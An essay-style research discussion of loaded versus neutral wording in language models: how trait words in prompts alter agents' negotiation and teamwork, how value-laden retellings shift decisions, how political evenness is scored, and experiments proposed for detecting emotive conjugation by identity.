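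Approval of Nora might spread to the act of voting against, and so to Omar, without any change in how the model weighs her reasons. Something similar apparently happened in the experiment with the zones. After steering the descriptions of visits to one zone, the researchers asked the models which zone a third person, Sam, would choose. Sam had never been to either zone, but the predictions about him shifted at least as much as the models' own choices, apparently because the pleasantness had become attached to the zone itself.

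A third member can help separate these. Suppose Priya also votes against the sale, but only because she misread the agenda. If steering makes the model's answers as favourable to her vote as to Omar's, the approval has probably spread to the vote itself. If the answers favour only Omar's vote, steering has more likely changed how the model evaluates the reasons.

There is some reason to expect a single vector to change both judgments. In the study by Liga and colleagues, the ten heads had about the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about evidence, such as verifying or trusting a statistic (ratio 0.99 with the word *morally*, interval 0.89 to 1.10). Blaming someone for poor reasoning and blaming her for bad conduct therefore seem to rely on much the same components. Yet the models' predictions did reflect which standard was involved. When the frame ended with "is a matter of" and followed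 five examples, the models gave words such as *evidence* or *logic* the highest probability for 81% of the phrases about evidence. So there may be a separate signal that a researcher could use to check which judgment her vector changed.

She could look for it with pairs like what they called *twins*, which keep the scene and the wording but change who suffers the consequences. For example, one story might be about failing to fasten your child's seatbelt and the other about failing to fasten your own. Twins about Nora would keep her conduct and the narrator's tone but change whether the valuation was relevant to her objection. If the vector from *firm* and *obstinate* gives the two stories different scores, it carries information about reasons as well as approval.

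A researcher who replies this way concedes to the critic that if the advice to Omar changes because the model weighs the reasons differently, *firm* and *obstinate* are not a minimal pair for approval of a person, even though every listed fact stayed the same. A philosopher who agrees with McDowell would add that the list can never be complete, because only someone who understands what people admire in firmness knows which facts belong on it. The researcher can't prove that she has asked every relevant question, but she can ask her critic to name one she left out and then put it to the model.

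## Loaded and neutral wording in prompts and in models' answers

A user can steer a model without editing its hidden states by writing a trait word such as *firm* or *obstinate* in the prompt. This is easier than building a steering vector, but the word's whole meaning can affect the output, and the user can't subtract the unwanted part.

### Two descriptions of a disagreeable agent

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested a harsh and a milder description of the same personality on *agents*. These are copies of a model that exchange messages and take actions to complete a task.

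The loaded version described each agent as unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic, with "very" before each word. These words are the unfavourable ends of seven scales for agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits, and come from Goldberg, Peabody's co-author. The milder version described each agent as direct, candid, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy.

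In one task, a buyer and a seller haggled over products such as a remote control for an air conditioner, with 100 runs for each model and prompt. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in agreement. It includes results for a third prompt, made from the favourable ends of Goldberg's scales.

| Model | Agreeable wording | No personality prompt | Milder wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
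| GPT-4o | 71 | 37 | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 31 | 10 | 0 |

Elsewhere the paper reports 40% for Claude without a personality prompt, which would make its drop larger. A fourth model, Grok-3, did not reach agreement under any prompt.

Agents prompted with "very uncooperative" still haggled, but they hardly ever closed a deal. To check whether they had simply taken the phrase as an order to refuse, the researchers told other agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. GPT-4o's agents moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs with the loaded wording, compared with 63% under the order to refuse and 95% without any personality prompt. Claude's agents moved in 36% of runs with the loaded wording and in none under the order to refuse.

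In another task, five agents developed a research idea together, and a language model counted the milestones they reached:

| Model | No personality prompt | Milder wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.47 | 8.90 | 3.53 |
| Grok-3 | 17.00 | 12.40 | 11.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.75 | 6.10 | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.47 | 12.80 | 10.83 |

With the milder wording, GPT-4o lost only 23% as many milestones as it did with the loaded wording. Grok-3 lost 89% as many and DeepSeek 93%, so softening the wording hardly helped them. Claude lost no milestones with either wording.

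When the agents wrote computer games together, only Grok-3's teams reached significantly fewer milestones with the loaded wording. One of Claude's agents called a teammate an "incompetent fool", but Claude's teams still did about as well as usual. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that the strict format of code keeps the quarrelling from affecting the result.

### What else changed between the prompts

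Keluskar and colleagues conclude that negatively loaded adjectives amplify the effect of a disagreeable personality but don't cause all of it. They suspect that earlier studies with such adjectives partly measured how models react to toxic language. Their evidence includes the agents' messages. With the loaded wording, questions, disagreements and suggestions made up 93% to 95% of each model's classified messages for GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek, and almost none accepted what a teammate had said. With the milder wording, that share ranged from 44% to 89% across the three models. A shared reaction to toxic language would explain why the models behaved so similarly with the loaded wording.

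But the two prompts also describe different people. *Harsh* and *direct* come fairly close to an emotive conjugation. *Distrustful* and *sceptical of consensus* are further apart, since a scientist can doubt what her colleagues all believe and still trust them as people. *Selfish* in the loaded prompt and *candid* in the milder one have no counterparts. Both traits matter in haggling, because a selfish seller wants more money and a candid one may admit the lowest price she would accept.

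The two prompts also differ in strength. The loaded one has *very* before all seven adjectives and the milder one has no intensifier, although the researchers' scale offered nine levels of intensity.

The milder prompt is not neutral either, since *candid* and *independent-minded* are compliments. GPT-4o's agreement rate still fell from 37% to 16% with that prompt, probably because of the traits it describes. If agents responded only to approval and disapproval, the compliments should have left the rate unchanged or raised it. The further fall to 1% could come from disapproval, the added selfishness and distrust, the seven *verys*, or some mixture.

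Another comparison counts against disapproval alone as the explanation. On the coding tasks, the researchers also used the unfavourable ends of the scales for conscientiousness and openness, at the same intensity. Although words like *careless* are disapproving, GPT-4o's share of questions, disagreements and suggestions was 50% and 43% with these prompts, compared with 44% without a prompt and 93% with the disagreeable one. Grok-3 showed the same pattern. As with the students who read about Donald, unfavourable words had their effect only when what they described was relevant. The results are still consistent with a narrower version of the researchers' reading, that models react to words that blame someone for treating others badly, as *unkind* and *selfish* do and *careless* mostly doesn't.

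### A crossed version

A better test would use Peabody's method, with four prompts instead of two. The following design is a proposal:

| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Holds out and speaks plainly | firm, frank, thrifty | obstinate, tactless, stingy |
| Gives way and speaks gently | flexible, tactful, generous | spineless, evasive, extravagant |

*Spineless* replaces *fickle* from the earlier set because haggling involves giving way to someone else. All four prompts have three adjectives and no *very*.

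The bottom row is the useful addition. These invented agreement rates show three patterns that the experiment could produce:

| Prompt | Disapproval itself prevents deals | Only the shared description matters | Disapproving words describe more extreme conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| firm, frank, thrifty | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| obstinate, tactless, stingy | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| flexible, tactful, generous | 70% | 60% | 60% |
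| spineless, evasive, extravagant | 50% | 60% | 75% |

In the first pattern, insulting an agent makes it harder to deal with, even if the insult is that it gives in too easily. In the last pattern, the insults imply too much of a trait, so they make a stubborn agent harder to deal with and a yielding one easier. The top two rows are much the same in both patterns, so comparing loaded with milder wording can't distinguish the patterns.

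*Firm* and *obstinate* would still differ in how the agent responds to reasons. The researcher could measure this by having the seller prove, in half the runs, that every other shop charges more. If buyers with the approving prompt raise their offers after seeing the proof and those with the disapproving prompt don't, the two prompts differ in more than approval.

### Loaded descriptions of the facts

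A prompt can also use loaded words to describe the situation instead of the agent's character. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 24,070 scenarios, including medical triage and US Supreme Court cases, in which a model chooses between two options. They recorded each model's choice, then had the scenario retold to favour the values behind the other option.

Models often change their answers after any rewording, so the researchers also tested plain paraphrases:

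| Model | Changed decision after value-laden retelling | Changed decision after plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 21.5% |

The last column shows that paraphrases alone changed about half as many decisions as loaded wording did. Without that baseline, a reader might attribute all the changes to loaded wording. Any experiment with *firm* and *obstinate* in the prompt needs the same paraphrase baseline.

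Hwang and colleagues intended the retellings to preserve the facts. In their example, a model decides whether to censor a post with "harmful ideology". One retelling describes the post as unsafe for people, and another describes it as a contested idea that raises an open debate. These descriptions can apply to different posts, since a recipe for home-made explosives is unsafe but isn't a contested idea, and a pamphlet on inheritance tax may be contested but safe. The models may therefore have changed their decisions because the retellings gave them different information about the post.

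*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) has a cleaner example, in which a report that 95% of patients survived a procedure is reworded to say that 5% died. Subtraction shows that the two versions agree, but no such calculation can show that *frugal* and *stingy* do.

### A score for political evenness

Models also choose loaded words. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques a model can use to favour one political side without openly taking it. One is "Emotional Conjugation (Russell Conjugation)", defined as describing the same action differently depending on the actor's alignment. In one of its examples, she *evolved her position* while he *flip-flopped*.

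*Evolved* and *flip-flopped*, like *firm* and *obstinate*, fit different conduct. Someone who changes her view once, after years of reading, has evolved, while someone who changes sides before every election has flip-flopped.

To score a model, the researchers used 50 pairs of topics from opposite sides of American and Western politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They made the same request about both topics in a pair, such as a paragraph on how bad each one is. Five kinds of request and four judgments (good, bad, right and wrong) produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model. Using the list of techniques as a guide, GPT-5.5 rated each pair of answers as showing no, slight or frequent bias. The average, as a percentage, is the model's *Sentiment Consistency*, and a higher score means more even treatment.

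GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% with itself as the judge, though the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, rose from 20.9% to 61.5% after training, the highest score of any model they tested.

For the training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. Qwen received the highest reward for helpful answers midway between the two. The helpfulness requirement stops a model from becoming even-handed by saying nothing. When the researchers instead gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its chat service, the model's consistency rose to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

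None of these figures measures emotive conjugation alone, because each pair of answers gets one grade for the whole list. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write an equally broad one of Islam, which is uneven treatment whatever adjectives it used. Qwen could have improved by making its refusals and caveats more even while still preferring *principled* for one side and *pig-headed* for the other.

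Counting the techniques separately would not entirely solve this, because they overlap. Calling a government a *regime* comes under "connotative charge" in the list, and calling inheritance tax a *death tax* comes under "defining the terms", but either could also count as conjugation. The topics are a bigger obstacle, because Obama and Reagan did different things. If a model calls one steadfast and the other stubborn, the judge can't tell from the words alone whether the model is biased or just describing their records.

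### The same act by different people

To isolate emotive conjugation, a study would have to keep the conduct the same, change who did it, and see which of two matched words the model chooses. No published study appears to do all three.

Several studies vary who is described but don't specify the conduct. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked models to assign words such as *wonderful*, *failure* and *agony* to either themselves or a rival. GPT-4o's most common response gave all the positive words to GPT and all the negative ones to Gemini. This resembles the vanity in Russell's "I am firm", but *wonderful* and *agony* don't describe the same thing, as *firm* and *pig-headed* can. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) had 56 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Almost all the models that hadn't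 been trained to follow instructions favoured their own group and disfavoured others. However, a model completing such a sentence can invent kind deeds for *us* and cruel ones for *them*, and describe both accurately.

*Talent or Luck?* (2025) comes closer by giving people of different identities the same outcome. It measures whether models credit the outcome to the person or to circumstances, but not which words they use to describe the person.

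The nearest case may be the word *terrorism*. Phan and colleagues cite work by Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas, who found that models more readily called a hypothetical incident terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if he was Christian or left-wing. Huff and Joshua Kertzer had earlier surveyed people. According to LSE's *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism*, the respondents used the word more readily if the perpetrator was Muslim and had policy goals. Most definitions of terrorism require policy goals, so these are a good reason to use the word, while religion is not. However, a reader who learns only that an attacker is Muslim may assume that he had political aims, and would then use the word because of a prejudice about the facts rather than as a harsher name for the same facts.

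*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested whether models label an attack differently depending on who carried it out. It used reports from Nigeria and Cameroon that the research project ACLED had already classified as battles, violence against civilians and so on. For the Nigerian reports, four small general-purpose models labelled events involving state forces as *violence against civilians* 18 to 36 percentage points less often than events involving other groups.

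Most of that gap may be real, since a model the researchers trained on such reports agreed with ACLED 97% of the time and still had a gap of 31 points. Changing only the actor in a report is a better test, because the rest of the report stays the same. In Cameroon, this changed 11% to 13% of the four models' labels, and neutral edits had about the same effect, though the samples were small. In Nigeria, adding the loaded phrase *unprovoked* changed 21% of labels across all the models tested and adding *using excessive force* changed 19%, compared with 4% for neutral edits. But both phrases also add information about the attack.

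Nora's story could be used for the missing experiment. The researcher would make Nora a Democrat in one version and a Republican in the other, keep everything else the same, and compare how likely the model is to continue with *firm* or *obstinate*. The sale of a village playing field suits this test because neither party has a known position on it. If the model chose *firm* over *obstinate* 60% of the time for the Democrat and 40% of the time for the Republican, the odds of *firm* would be 2.25 times as high for the Democrat. Changing *Nora* to *Clara* would show how much the odds shift after an irrelevant change.

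The researcher should then ask the model whether Nora read the valuation. If the answer is yes more often for the Democrat, the model is making different assumptions about the two women, and its adjectives may fit those assumptions. If the answers are the same for both but the adjectives still differ, the model is describing the same conduct in kinder or harsher words depending on the woman's party, as in Russell's joke.

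In longer answers, a model can choose from far more than two words. *The Russell Conjugation Illuminator* relies on a model trained to flag loaded terms, and a researcher could use a similar tool to find possible loaded terms in these answers. People would still have to check each term against what the person in the text had done.
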